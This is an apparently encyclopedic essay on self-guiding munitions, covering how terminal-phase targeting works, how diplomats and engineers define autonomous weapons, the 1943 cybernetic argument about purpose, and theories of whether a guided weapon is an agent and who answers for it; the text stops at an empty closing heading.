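# Self-guiding munitions: whether their assigned goals make them agents, and who answers for them

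## What terminal-phase targeting is and what is in dispute

In terminal-phase targeting, a munition's own sensor finds the target, or tracks one already found, during the last part of its flight, with no operator steering. Homing torpedoes, many guided missiles, loitering munitions (which can wait over an area before they strike) and some small attack drones finish their attacks this way. People still launch these weapons and set their assigned objective, which may be one particular ship that an officer has been watching for an hour, or any vehicle of a certain type in a certain area. Philosophers, lawyers and governments disagree about how to describe a weapon that completes an attack on such instructions, and who must answer for what it hits.

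### One attack from launch to impact

Suppose an aircraft's crew fires a missile at a warship beyond the horizon. Engineers divide the flight into a boost phase, a midcourse phase and a terminal phase. *Missile Guidance*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, notes that different methods of sensing and steering suit each phase.

Most of the human work comes before launch. Somebody has to locate the ship, establish that it is a lawful target, and give the missile a route and a description of what to look for. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes NATO's procedure for planned attacks. Staff officers develop a candidate target, check it against the law and the rules of engagement, and rank it against others. The people who carry out the attack must still confirm that the object they are about to strike is the one approved.

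During boost, the motor brings the missile up to speed. The crew decides whether to fire. With some weapons, the crew cannot influence the missile after launch.

The midcourse phase covers most of the distance. The ship may still be outside the range of the missile's seeker, the sensor it homes with, so the missile navigates towards the place where the crew expects the ship to be. Some munitions accept corrections from an operator over a data link, while others use only the data the crew entered before launch. Without corrections, that data becomes outdated as the ship moves. A ship moving at ten metres a second travels three kilometres during a five-minute flight.

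In the terminal phase, the seeker detects the ship. Until impact, the guidance system repeatedly calculates how far the missile's course is from one that would hit the ship, and the missile turns to reduce the difference. The operator's role at this stage varies. The crew of the aircraft that launched the missile may already be flying home. Operators of certain loitering munitions, however, supervise the search and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017).

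The type of seeker also affects how much a person still has to do. A passive seeker detects emissions from the target, such as heat or noise. An active seeker sends out its own signal, often radar, and follows the reflection. A semi-active seeker follows the reflection of a signal sent from elsewhere. For instance, a soldier on the ground or a second aircraft points a laser at the target, and the bomb steers towards the reflected light. The bomb homes by its own sensor but depends on someone keeping the laser on the target.

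According to Aerospaceweb's *Missile Guidance*, active homing missiles are often called "fire-and-forget" because the launching aircraft doesn't have to illuminate the target after launch. In this common sense, a fire-and-forget munition is one that needs no guidance from its operator after launch. SIPRI uses the term more narrowly, for munitions that nobody can re-target or redirect in mid-flight, which excludes a missile that needs no guidance but can still receive it. Neither definition specifies how much the operator chose before launch.

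### What the operator picks and what the weapon must find

A seeker locks on when it singles out one object in its field of view and begins to follow it. It can lock on before or after launch, and the timing affects how sure the operator can be of what the weapon will hit.

The most tightly constrained weapons follow a single object chosen by the operator. The seeker locks on before launch, so the operator can check which object it is following before firing. The weapon then keeps that object in view and steers toward it. Some drones do much the same late in their flight. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist interviewed for ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, describes Ukrainian weapons that can continue to the target when jamming cuts the data link in the last kilometre.

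When the target is a warship beyond the horizon, the link between the ship chosen and the ship hit is looser. The target is out of the seeker's range or line of sight when the crew fires, so the missile must find it after launch. The crew has a particular ship in mind, but the missile carries only a position and some features to look for. A 2025 United States paper, which Sari quotes, describes the operator as firing when he or she anticipates that the weapon will lock on to the intended target. Hitting that target therefore depends on the crew's forecast that the ship will be roughly where they expect and that nothing else within the seeker's view will resemble it. If a second ship of the same class has sailed into the area, the missile may strike that one while working as designed.

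A third possibility is that the operator picks only a kind of object and an area. The weapon then carries a target profile, a stored description that it compares with what it senses. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives as examples the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. In Sari's account, the weapon searches the area, tests whether each object it detects belongs to the category, treats a match as approval to attack, and then attacks. If several objects match, it may also have to rank them. People have supplied the profile and the limits of the area, and SIPRI notes that the operator of this type of missile has to judge beforehand whether friendly forces or civilians might be inside those limits. But nobody has picked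 the specific object that the weapon hits, and in the ICRC's view the user cannot determine in advance what it will be, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

A missile's seeker may run the same comparison on the same signals whether it is looking for one chosen ship or any ship of that class. Sari similarly observes that a weapon aimed at one object gradually becomes a weapon aimed at a kind as the crew widens the conditions of release, so that the seeker may acquire any member of a class within a search area. Much of the difference then depends on what the crew knows about the area. Choosing the kind comes close to choosing the object if only one object there could match, but not if ten could.

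Loitering is a separate matter, which concerns how long a weapon can stay in the air and search or wait. SIPRI's 2017 report gives times from ten minutes for the Switchblade, an American munition that a soldier can carry, to nine hours for the Israeli Harpy NG. It reported that most loitering weapons of that time operated under remote control. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, likewise found that many reportedly need an operator to approve the strike. Where nobody has to approve it, a long wait adds a further difficulty, because a road that was empty at launch may have a bus on it several hours later.

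### What "autonomous" covers

Missile engineers and diplomats mean different things by "autonomous". Electronics For You, a trade magazine, calls a missile with active radar autonomous in the terminal phase because the launching aircraft can switch off its radar and leave. SIPRI points out that in this usage the word means only that the missile finds its pre-assigned target by itself.

The diplomatic usage developed around international humanitarian law (IHL) and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). IHL governs conduct in armed conflict and obliges the parties, among other things, to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The CCW, a 1980 treaty, prohibits or restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, and its 128 member states decide by consensus. These states discuss rules for autonomous weapons in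 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE), whose mandate now covers 2027 and 2028, as the news site Anews reports.

Under most definitions used in these discussions, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention after activation. A missile that tracks a ship chosen by its launch crew is autonomous in the engineering sense but does not meet this definition. The ICRC states that locking on to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon an autonomous weapon system, and Sari reports that delegations to the GGE widely take the same view of missiles that lock on to a predetermined target after launch. A munition that searches an area for anything matching its target profile is autonomous in both senses.

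After the first CCW talks on the subject, Scharre, an analyst of military technology, wrote that the participants seemed unsure what they were talking about and that the word "autonomy" was itself a source of confusion. The word "select" is almost as confusing. Sari asks whether it covers the operator's choice of a category as well as the machine's discovery of an instance. If it covers both, people and the machine share the selection even when the weapon targets a kind of vehicle. If it covers only the discovery, the machine does all the selecting, but only because the definition leaves out what people contributed. United States policy and the GGE's drafts both rely on whether an operator has already chosen the particular target or group of targets, which helps in clear cases. There is disagreement even about landmines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, whereas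 Sari holds that a mine merely reacts to whatever sets it off and does not choose between candidates.

None of the three arrangements requires machine learning. The ICRC stresses that weapons that select their own targets can be technically rudimentary, and the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) dates automatic target recognition to the 1970s. A selection rule can be very short. According to SIPRI, Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles, checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path would hit the ship and whether its speed is within set limits. CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, drew a comparison with the chess computer Deep Blue, which plays chess on its own without being self-aware.

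A weapon can also contain artificial intelligence without being an autonomous weapon system. The ICRC gives the example of software that handles surveillance or navigation. CEPA, a policy institute that works on defence technology, says onboard computer vision speeds up particular tasks but does not by default make a weapon fully autonomous. Machine learning can change the range of objects a weapon recognises and the settings in which it recognises them. It can also make the weapon harder to predict, especially if the weapon's functioning keeps changing after activation.

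### Three questions

A goal-directed system behaves in ways that correct deviations from some end state. SIPRI defines guided munitions in nearly these terms, as projectiles that correct errors of aim by homing in on a target or aim-point, so the missile closing on the warship plainly behaves in a goal-directed way. The dispute is over whether the goal is in any sense the missile's own, or whether it belongs entirely to the crew and the missile only carries it out. The question is harder when the crew has specified a kind of ship rather than a particular one, because the missile's own comparison then determines which ship it pursues.

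*Does having a goal make a munition an agent?* An agent is a system that acts on its own account, though theories of agency differ on what this takes. A moral agent is an agent that others can hold to moral requirements and blame for breaking them. A responsible party is a person or institution that must answer for an act or its results, whoever or whatever carried it out. A thermostat corrects deviations from a set temperature, but few people would call it an agent. Most people would call a dog an agent but not a moral agent, and when it bites a visitor, the responsible party is usually its owner. So showing that a missile is goal-directed does not show that it is an agent, and even if a missile were an agent, a human being could be answerable for everything it did.

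*Who answers for the objective?* Several people can help set a munition's objective. SIPRI reports that operators of one Norwegian anti-ship missile turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and heat models for a library of potential targets, and set the zones where the missile may fly and attack. Someone then decides to fire. If the missile sinks the wrong ship, the mistake may lie in the library, the zones or the decision to fire. Or no one may have made a mistake that deserves blame. Some philosophers fear that autonomous weapons will create a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to answer for a harm but no one can fairly be held answerable for it.

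States have at least agreed that responsibility does not pass to the machine. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, reports that the members of the CCW agreed in 2019 that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapon systems. The ICRC adds that those who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack must themselves determine whether it is lawful. To do this, a crew that has chosen one ship can examine that ship, but a crew that has chosen a kind of ship and an area has to assess in advance every strike that might occur there while the weapon is active.

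Governments disagree about how far existing law already deals with this. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a handbook from the United Nations disarmament research institute, reports that states agree IHL applies to autonomous weapons but dispute how it applies and whether a new treaty is needed as well. Supporters of a treaty argue that the core rules date from a time when only humans made the judgements they require. The institute's earlier research traced many of the differences to long-standing disagreements over how to interpret IHL, which autonomous weapons have amplified.

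## The homing torpedo and the 1943 argument about purpose

The best-known argument that a munition can have a purpose of its own dates from the Second World War. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) put a target-seeking torpedo in the same class as purposeful animals and people, and excluded clocks and guns. They thought scientists had mistakenly dropped the idea of purpose because teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a reputation for making later events cause earlier ones. They argued that purpose in their sense does not imply this, and they took their model of it from engineering.

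The idea came out of work on air defence. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. The paper treats machines and animals alike, which reflects the thinking of Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist. It became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

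### What makes behaviour purposeful

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes an object by what affects it and what it does to its surroundings, and sets aside how it works inside. The paper defines behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings. This covers almost everything, so the paper divides behaviour into classes.

Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which uses energy that stays outside it. A torpedo driven by its own motor is active.

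"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For the torpedo, this would be contact with a ship.

Some purposeful behaviour involves feedback, meaning signals from the goal modify the behaviour as it happens. A homing torpedo uses feedback because it keeps listening and turning. A frog's strike at a fly does not, because it is over too quickly for anything the frog sees on the way to change it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour that uses feedback. Such behaviour may also be predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it.

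A clock fails the test for purpose. Its makers had a purpose and its movement is orderly, but the movement does not tend towards any final condition, since the hands reach twelve and carry on. A gun fails because reaching a goal is no part of how it performs. People fire guns for many purposes, but a gun works just as well when fired at random. A homing torpedo contains the mechanism that relates its movement to the target, and "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

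"Intrinsically" here doesn't imply that the torpedo came up with the goal, though many philosophers use the word more strictly. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) traces the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic purpose to Aristotle and Kant. A knife's purpose is extrinsic because it comes from the knife's maker or user, while a living thing's purposes are intrinsic because they come from its own activity. A torpedo's purpose is extrinsic in this sense, however well it steers. Nahas argues that the 1943 account left the distinction unclear, and its critics repeatedly raised this point.

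The line between gun and torpedo is also less clear than the examples suggest. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" allows that someone might set a machine to strike a luminous object even though it cannot sense light, and counts this as purposeful behaviour without feedback. It is hard to see how that machine differs from an aimed gun. A missile flying to coordinates that its crew entered before launch raises the same doubt. The torpedo is a better case because it keeps responding to the target after launch.

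### Steering by error

The 1943 account of purpose relies on negative feedback, in which a machine's distance from its goal determines what it does next, and each action works to reduce that distance. Engineers also use "feedback" for positive feedback, in which part of a machine's output returns as input and adds to the original signal.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose a torpedo hears a ship 40 degrees to the right of its heading. At regular intervals it measures this error and turns towards the ship by *g* times the error, where *g* is a number that its designers have chosen. The error that remains is

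new error = old error − *g* × old error = (1 − *g*) × old error.

With *g* = 0.5, each turn removes half the error, which falls from 40 degrees to 20, 10 and 5.

The same torpedo does less well if the ship is moving. If the ship's movement adds four degrees to the error between corrections, the error goes from 40 degrees to 24, 16, 12, 10 and 9, and settles near 8, where each turn removes the four degrees that the ship adds. A predictive torpedo would have the cat's advantage over the amoeba, because it would allow for those four degrees in advance and could bring the error down to zero.

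With *g* = 2.5, a torpedo with an error of 40 degrees turns 100 degrees and ends up 60 degrees off on the other side, an error of −60. It then turns back 150 degrees, which leaves an error of 90, and the next turn leaves an error of −135, with the ship now behind it. The error shrinks only if *g* is between 0 and 2. At 1.5 the torpedo still overshoots, but it settles, with errors of −20, 10 and then −5. At exactly 2, the error alternates between 40 and −40 forever.

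Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure without the algebra. They imagined a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots. The light then stimulates it even more strongly from the other side, so it turns back too far, and its swings grow until it misses the light. They attributed this to feedback with too little damping to keep its corrections from overshooting. They saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The researchers conjectured that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

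The patient never gets his drink, but nobody doubts that he was trying to drink. The torpedo with *g* = 2.5 turns towards the ship at every correction and still ends up pointing away from it. The goal of a movement therefore cannot simply be the condition in which the movement ends. An observer needs some other way to identify the goal, and the words "may be interpreted as directed" do not provide one. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" acknowledges that its definition of purposeful behaviour is relatively vague.

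### Taylor's objections and the car

In 1950 *Philosophy of Science*, the journal that had published the 1943 paper, printed an exchange about it. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, began with the definitions. He argued that if behaviour is any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings, a still object behaves whenever the objects around it move. He also questioned the word "correlation", which the 1943 paper used once without defining it. In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship.

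The definition of purpose covers far too much when read this loosely. When a car with jammed steering drives into a lamp post, it supplies its own energy and reaches a final condition in a very definite spatial relation to another object. The definition excludes this case only because no one would interpret hitting the lamp post as the car's purpose. Taylor's deeper objection was that we cannot identify the goal of a lifeless thing's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. If he was right, the torpedo seems purposeful because we already know what people use torpedoes for.

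In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. The passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, also concerns a car, which follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering it instead of a human being.

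Feedback helps to distinguish this car from the one with jammed steering. If the man dodges, the pursuing car turns after him, but if someone had moved the lamp post a metre to the left, the other car would have gone straight past it. Observers can run this test without knowing who or what is driving, or what anybody intended. Rosenblueth and Wiener have the stronger argument on this point, because the car's pursuit of the man is a fact about the car, however a spectator describes it.

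However, the test does not show that the purpose is to run the man down. Until the last moment, a driver who only wanted to frighten him might steer exactly the same way. We would decide between the two purposes by asking the driver or relying on what we know about people. If the driver were a machine, we would look at its design and perhaps ask the designers what they intended.

Taylor conceded in a rejoinder that the reply had clarified matters and that he owed readers his own account of purpose. He analysed purposive behaviour in terms of desire and belief. On this account, someone acts purposively when he wants an outcome, believes that an action will help bring it about, and acts for that reason. He credited Ducasse's *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* with suggesting this analysis. He also pointed out that a person, unlike those observing him, need not infer his purpose from his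 behaviour. The driver of the pursuing car knows what he is after before he turns the wheel.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could hardly deny this, since their own account of purpose began with voluntary action. When we decide to drink, they wrote, we choose the purpose and the muscles follow. But Taylor's alternative has a difficulty too, because he used "belief" very broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. If beliefs of this kind count, it is less obvious why a torpedo's readiness to turn towards a noise could not count as something like a belief that a ship is there. Taylor's argument needs a reason to exclude machines, and later theories of agency disagree about what that reason might be.

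### An empty sea and a decoy

Suppose a crew fires a torpedo towards a ship that has already left the area. The torpedo runs to the expected position, picks up no sound, and sinks when its fuel is gone. The 1943 definition describes a goal as a relation between the torpedo and another object, but here there is no other object, and there are no signals from a goal for feedback to use.

Israel Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) calls this the difficulty of the missing goal-object. People search purposefully for things that are not there, and sometimes for things that have never existed. An account that treats purpose as a relation to an actual object cannot cover these cases.

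Someone defending the definition could answer that the torpedo had no purpose on this run. But suppose two identical torpedoes are both running straight and detecting no sound, and one has a ship a few kilometres ahead, still too far away to detect. They are doing exactly the same thing, so it would be strange for only one of them to be doing it on purpose. The defender could instead say that the goal was the ship the crew expected to find. The crew would surely agree, but this answer takes the goal from the crew's minds instead of the torpedo's behaviour, which is what Taylor accused the 1943 paper of doing all along.

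A more promising answer is that the torpedo would turn towards a ship if one came within hearing. This is true even in an empty sea, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The answer explains purpose by a disposition to respond, without mentioning desires. Most philosophers who worked on such questions in the decades after 1943 tried to replace talk of goals with neutral terms, as Simon (1976) observed in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*. Tugby, however, rejects reductive accounts in *Teleology*, arguing that goals are genuine features of the world and that many cases of goal-directedness rest on the powers of things.

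The dispositional answer fits the torpedo poorly because the torpedo would also turn towards other things that make the right noise. If the ship is there after all and its crew releases a decoy that imitates its sound, the torpedo may detect the decoy, correct its heading and strike it. The feedback has then worked, and the torpedo has reached a definite relation to a real object outside itself. By the 1943 definition, the decoy was its goal and the torpedo succeeded.

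The crew that fired the torpedo at a ship would say that it failed when it attacked a decoy instead, and in ordinary speech they would be right. But nothing in the torpedo's behaviour was a failure, because its heading error fell towards zero just as it would have on the way to the ship. The attack was a mistake only relative to the assigned objective, which the crew had in mind but the torpedo carried only in part. A human helmsman steering by the same sound would turn away if he learned that it came from a decoy, because he wanted the ship and had taken the sound as a sign of it.

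Engineers can improve the torpedo so that it checks other features and ignores this decoy. The goal revealed by its behaviour then becomes narrower, but it will still treat a better imitation exactly as it treats a ship. Scheffler raised the related problem of multiple goals. A torpedo closing on a ship is also closing on the ship's hull, the source of a certain noise and a certain patch of water, and its course alone does not show which of these is its goal. Experiments with decoys and moving ships can rule some of them out. The remaining description is in terms of whatever the sensor responds to, which may closely match the crew's target but is not identical to it. A target profile differs in the same way from the enemy vehicles it is supposed to pick out.

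### Serving a purpose and having one

Hans Jonas, a philosopher who wrote about the nature of living things, thought cybernetics had gone wrong at a more basic level. In a 1953 critique, he distinguished serving a purpose from having one. Sachs (2022) reconstructs Jonas's argument about the torpedo in a draft paper, *Naturalized Teleology*. If a human pilot steers the torpedo towards a ship, the purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is the instrument for carrying it out. Suppose the pilot is then replaced by a regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder. The regulator is one more mechanical part, and Jonas saw no reason to think it acquires a purpose by taking the pilot's place. In his view, the purpose doesn't pass to the torpedo as a whole either.

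Jonas held that the torpedo has no needs. An animal must keep taking things in from its surroundings to stay alive, so what it finds there matters to it, and it acts because of what it needs or cares about. Jonas thought that feedback may be necessary for that kind of purpose but can never be sufficient. No improvement in steering would therefore answer his objection, because even a torpedo that recognised every decoy would have nothing at stake in hitting the ship.

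Being somebody's instrument does not rule out having purposes, though. The pilot serves the purposes of the officers who gave the orders but also has his or her own, and a sheepdog serves a farmer while plainly wanting to chase sheep. Jonas's case therefore depends mainly on need. He argued from experience that we recognise purpose in other living things because we are alive ourselves and know need from the inside. A critic may find that a weak foundation, since it gives no way of settling a disputed case. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, also doubts that a tendency towards an end state is enough, but argues from a simpler comparison. A pendulum returns to rest and a woodpecker hunts for grubs, but only the woodpecker is goal-directed. Bedau explains the difference in terms of value. The 1943 paper could exclude the pendulum because it does not supply its own energy, but this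 would not exclude the torpedo, which does.

The best answer from the cybernetic side distinguishes who set a goal from where it now operates. *The Things We Do*, a book on purposeful behaviour, uses a car's cruise control as its example. The driver sets the system's goal by pressing a button at 65 miles an hour. From then on the car compares its speed with that value, now stored in the car, and adjusts the engine to reduce any difference, uphill or down, while the driver thinks about something else.

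On this account, the torpedo can also have a goal when there is no ship to hear, because its stored standard is a heading error of zero, which doesn't depend on a ship being there. William Powers, a control theorist, applied the idea of a stored standard to people in *The Control of Perception* (1973). He agreed with the behaviourists that there is mechanism in behaviour, but held that the mechanism can have "inner purposes in the full humanistic sense". In his model, higher control systems in a person set the standards for lower ones. A man's wish to drink sets the position that his hand must reach, and the hand's own control loop gets it there.

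Powers's reply gives purpose a respectable mechanical explanation, but it also shows how little of this structure a simple homing torpedo has. Its designers and crew supplied its standard, and it has no need or wish of its own that could lead it to revise that standard. Some recent philosophy of biology concedes more to Jonas. Sachs defends an account on which an organism's parts and processes keep one another going, so that its activity sustains the organism itself. He agrees with Jonas that feedback alone could not explain living purpose, but thinks that this different kind of circular organisation can. A torpedo does not have this organisation, since it does nothing to maintain itself and is destroyed when it succeeds.

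A narrower claim than "intrinsically purposeful" survives these objections. Anyone can check whether a munition is goal-directed by moving its target and seeing whether the munition follows, a test that a shell from a gun will fail. Passing the test shows which quantity the weapon keeps near a set value. It does not show that the outcome matters to the weapon, and it cannot show that the weapon is following what its crew meant it to hit.

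## Is a guided munition an agent?

A homing weapon is goal-directed, but people gave it its goal and it has nothing at stake in reaching it. Theories of agency differ on whether this kind of goal-directedness is enough to make it an agent. Much of the disagreement is about whether a weapon's history matters and whether its makers count as part of the system being assessed.

Four weapons help to compare the theories. An ordinary artillery shell goes where the gun's aim, the propellant and the air take it. A locked missile follows one truck that the missile's crew chose before firing. A searching munition circles over an area and attacks any vehicle that matches a target profile engineers wrote by hand. A trained drone does the same job, but recognises vehicles with a neural network, a program whose internal settings a computer has adjusted using many example pictures. Training ended before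 delivery, so the settings stay the same in flight.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) says that cruise missiles and torpedoes have very limited autonomy in how they approach a target. Something could have that much autonomy without being an agent.

### Goals that explain behaviour

Daniel Dennett's test is one of the easiest to pass. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways to predict what a thing will do. We can apply the laws of physics to it. We can assume that it works as its designers intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. Or we can take the intentional stance, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. Kenton, Kumar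 and colleagues put the idea in terms of optimisation in *Discovering Agents* (2022), writing that we can usefully understand an agent's behaviour as an attempt to optimise an objective.

The strategy does not help with the shell. Gunners predict where it will land from its speed, its angle and the wind. Assuming that the shell wants to reach a crossroads would make their predictions worse, because something that wanted to get there would correct for a gust, which the shell cannot do. With the locked missile, a truck driver who has never heard of seekers can predict that it will follow him if he turns off the road. An observer can predict still more about the searching munition, such as that it will ignore a tractor and attack a truck.

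The trained drone is a mixed case. Its developers often cannot tell from the network's settings why it classifies one object as a truck and not another, so they may simply say it "thinks" the object is a truck. But if nearly every truck in the training pictures stood on a muddy road, the drone may overlook a truck on snow, a failure nobody would expect from a system that wanted to find trucks. Dennett would probably still have called all three guided weapons agents, in the modest sense in which he said a thermostat has a few beliefs.

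Researchers have tried to turn "useful for prediction" into a number. Kenton and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal on which an agent is a system whose behaviour we can describe much more briefly once we mention its objective. They object that this looks only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe could then pass as an agent that minimises the flow of water. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare how well we predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, more or less reliably, with how well we predict them by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single repeated choice, the score comes to

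score = average of log₂ (predicted probability of the choice made ÷ its probability under random choice).

Suppose a weapon turns left or right at each step. If it always turns towards the truck, assuming that it is chasing the truck raises the predicted probability of each turn from ½ to 1, a gain of one bit per turn. If it turns towards the truck three times in four, the best prediction based on that assumption gains 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.19 bits per turn. This calculation can't be applied to the shell, because it never turns.

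The score always applies to a weapon paired with a proposed goal. As with the torpedo and the decoy, the highest-scoring goal may be to follow a patch of heat rather than the truck the crew meant to target.

A difficulty remains for Dennett. An engineer with a full description of the missile and enough time could predict every movement of the fins without mentioning a truck. If an agent is whatever a predictor finds it useful to treat as one, the missile seems to be an agent for the driver but not for the engineer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a paper on these attempts at measurement, takes its title from this worry. Dennett answered that the pattern exists whether or not anybody needs it to make predictions. An engineer who computed one flight in full would still miss that the missile would have reached the truck by any of a hundred other roads. This is a good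 defence of the claim that the missile is goal-directed, but it doesn't show that this kind of goal-directedness is enough for agency.

Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that an agent must have two kinds of internal state: representational states, which depict how things are, and motivational states, which specify how things should be. It must also be able to act on the two together to make its surroundings match the specification. Their book *Group Agency* (2011) is about whether companies and parliaments can be agents, but it starts with a small robot that roams a table top and sets fallen cylinders upright.

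Nothing inside a plain shell depicts anything outside it. In the locked missile, the seeker's signal depicts the truck's direction, but the motivational state is hard to find. In a simple missile, a circuit may run straight from that signal to the fins, in which case the specification is just the circuit's layout. The searching munition is a clearer case because its operators can change its motivational state without changing how it depicts the scene. If they replace the profile of a truck with that of a radar station, the munition will fly somewhere else in the same scene. The trained drone also has both kinds of state. Training has changed only how it depicts the scene, and people still decide which recognised objects it should attack.

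All three guided weapons count as agents under List and Pettit's definition, though the locked missile barely qualifies. A critic will say that the definition is too broad. *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, an essay on explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, illustrates much the same structure with a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will warm it, and closes the switch. Anyone who finds it absurd to call a thermostat an agent will not accept the definition.

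They can reply that they set a stricter test for responsibility than for agency. An agent is fit to be held responsible only if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge its options, and controls which of them it takes. A munition cannot judge whether a strike is right, so on their account it can be an agent without being answerable for anything.

### Who did the learning

Fred Dretske thought that a state inside a system counts as the system's reason for acting only if the system's own learning gave the state that role. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he separated the cause that triggers a behaviour from the cause that earlier arranged for this trigger to have this effect. For example, *The Nature of Consciousness*, a popular summary of such theories, explains that a thermostat turns on the furnace because the temperature has fallen, and also because people designed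 it to do so when that happens.

Suppose, by contrast, that a rat in a laboratory box gets food for pressing a bar only while a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain registers the light from the start, but at first it doesn't affect the pressing. As the food arrives, the state gains control over the pressing, and it does so because it registers the light. From then on the rat has a belief that helps to explain what it does. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* points out that Dretske requires a desire as well as a belief. A rat that has just eaten may see the light and not press the bar.

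The shell registers nothing. In the locked missile, a signal registers the truck's direction, but it moves the fins only because engineers connected the two. The searching munition works the same way, and engineers also wrote its profile. Like the thermostat, these weapons behave as they do for their makers' reasons.

The trained drone looks like a better candidate for agency, since nobody wrote its description of a truck. During training, internal states that registered trucks gained control over the network's output because they registered trucks. However, that output was a label, which engineers then connected to the steering. The training also took place on the developers' computers before the finished settings were copied into this drone, so the drone itself has learned nothing.

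Dretske treated instinct in a similar way. A moth dives at the sound of a bat because natural selection favoured moths with that wiring, and he did not credit the individual moth with a reason. A drone that kept learning from its own flights would be closer to the rat.

Dretske's requirement has the strange result that two drones could behave alike in every situation, yet only one would act for reasons. This would happen if a technician, by coincidence, typed into one drone exactly the settings that the other had learned in flight. Only the drone that learned its settings would act for reasons. A critic can say that systems usually acquire reasons by learning, but that having reasons does not require learning. Dretske could answer that he set out to explain a system's behavior, and that only one of the drones behaves as it does because it learned that this works. That is a fair answer about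 explanation, but it matters less to somebody deciding whether to launch one of the drones, who needs to know what it will do.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, also define agency in terms of change over time, but without referring to beliefs or desires. An agent must be interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning it can change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, which is roughly the set of features an observer has chosen to record.

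The shell keeps moving without further stimulus, so it may count as autonomous in this limited sense, but it has no rules to change. The locked missile is interactive, and it is also autonomous if its motor and timers run without outside signals. It is not adaptable, because it follows the same steering rule from launch to impact.

Whether the searching munition is adaptable depends on the level of description. Its rules seem to change if an observer records only its flight, in which it circles for an hour, ignores a dozen vehicles and then dives at one. An observer who can also see the program finds that it follows one fixed rule, which is to circle until something matches and then dive. The trained drone's rules are also fixed in flight, but training changed them thoroughly, so the drone is adaptable at a level that covers its whole history.

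Floridi and Sanders separate morality from responsibility. They treat morality as a threshold on the recorded features, and an agent is evil if any of its actions violates the threshold. On this view, if an observer sets the threshold at no strikes on buses, a drone that qualifies as an agent and hits a bus is evil, even though it has no mental states and bears no responsibility. They regard widening the class of moral agents in this way as the main drawback of their approach.

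The dependence on levels is harder to accept, because an observer could make a weapon an agent, or stop it being one, by choosing what to record. Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, argues that a level has no bearing on moral agency if it separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It also raises the practical question of whether a program that changes itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. The designers of the trained drone could not use this excuse, because its program does not change after delivery.

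### Where the weapon ends and its makers begin

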